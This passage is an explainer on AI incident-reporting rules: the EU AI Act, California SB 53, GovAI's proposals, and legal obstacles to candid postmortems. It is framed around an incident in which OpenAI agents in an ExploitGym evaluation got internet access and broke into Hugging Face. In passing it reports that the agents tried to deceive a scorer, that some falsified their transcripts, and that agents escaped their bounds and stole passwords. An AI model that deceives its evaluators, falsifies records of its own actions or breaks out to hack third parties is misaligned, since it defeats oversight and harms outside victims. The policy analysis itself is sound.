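The reporting deadlines are short, but they apply only to incidents that meet narrow definitions. Article 3 of the EU AI Act limits serious incidents to those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that steals passwords from a software company may cause none of these. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity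 breaches but isn't binding.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, which has signed, found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so a first report under the five-day rule would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

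California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

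The Hugging Face agents came closest to the last kind, since they tried to deceive a scorer and some falsified parts of their transcripts. ExploitGym tests hacking, so one could argue that it wasn't designed to produce deception. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials nevertheless said the incident fell below the threshold. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have made this incident reportable. Fischer and Presta think no escape so far has clearly met the standard.

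GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to attribute actions to particular agents, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Under such requirements, OpenAI might have had to report the agents' internet access in May. A regulator with similar reports from other developers could then have warned all of them.

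An agent may try to cross a boundary and be blocked thousands of times a day. If a broad reporting duty counts every blocked attempt as a near miss, the regulator will get more reports than anyone can read. It would be more practical to require an individual report each time an agent crosses a boundary, and a quarterly count of blocked attempts.

### Why companies hesitate to be candid

A good postmortem records what failed, what staff knew and when they knew it. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same information. Engineers can learn from OpenAI's entry for 27 June that the company needs a rule for stopping an evaluation. A lawyer could use the same entry to argue that OpenAI had notice of the danger two weeks before the break-in and let the evaluation continue.

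Earlier in August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Legal pressure can therefore protect evidence that investigators need, but it also gives staff a reason to write less down.

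Criminal liability may be a smaller worry. The main US law against hacking requires intentional access without authorization, and Fischer and Presta say it's hard to identify a responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. But a victim can sue for negligence without showing that anyone intended the attack. That claim depends a good deal on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and internal warnings help show that it could.

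Companies can have lawyers direct the investigation. OpenAI says it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help its outside lawyers. In the United States, a company can often withhold documents that it prepared for legal advice, although it can't hide the underlying facts. This lets people speak more freely in private. It can also keep the frankest analysis from the engineers who need it, because sharing a document widely may weaken the legal protection. The public version then tends to be vague. For example, OpenAI said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", without identifying a decision or a reason.

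A company's blameless policy doesn't solve this, since its promise not to punish an engineer doesn't bind a court. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbors, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Aviation has two versions. US law bars parties in a damages suit from using the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident reports as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collect. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

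A safe harbor for AI incidents would have to be narrow. If it shielded a developer from every claim, Hugging Face would have to pay for the damage from someone else's experiment. A better rule would protect the analysis in a report filed promptly, such as a discussion of why the on-call staff let the evaluation run, but still let courts obtain the logs and the victim sue. It should also exclude a developer that knew of a breach and kept quiet, which would have given OpenAI a reason to call Australia in August.
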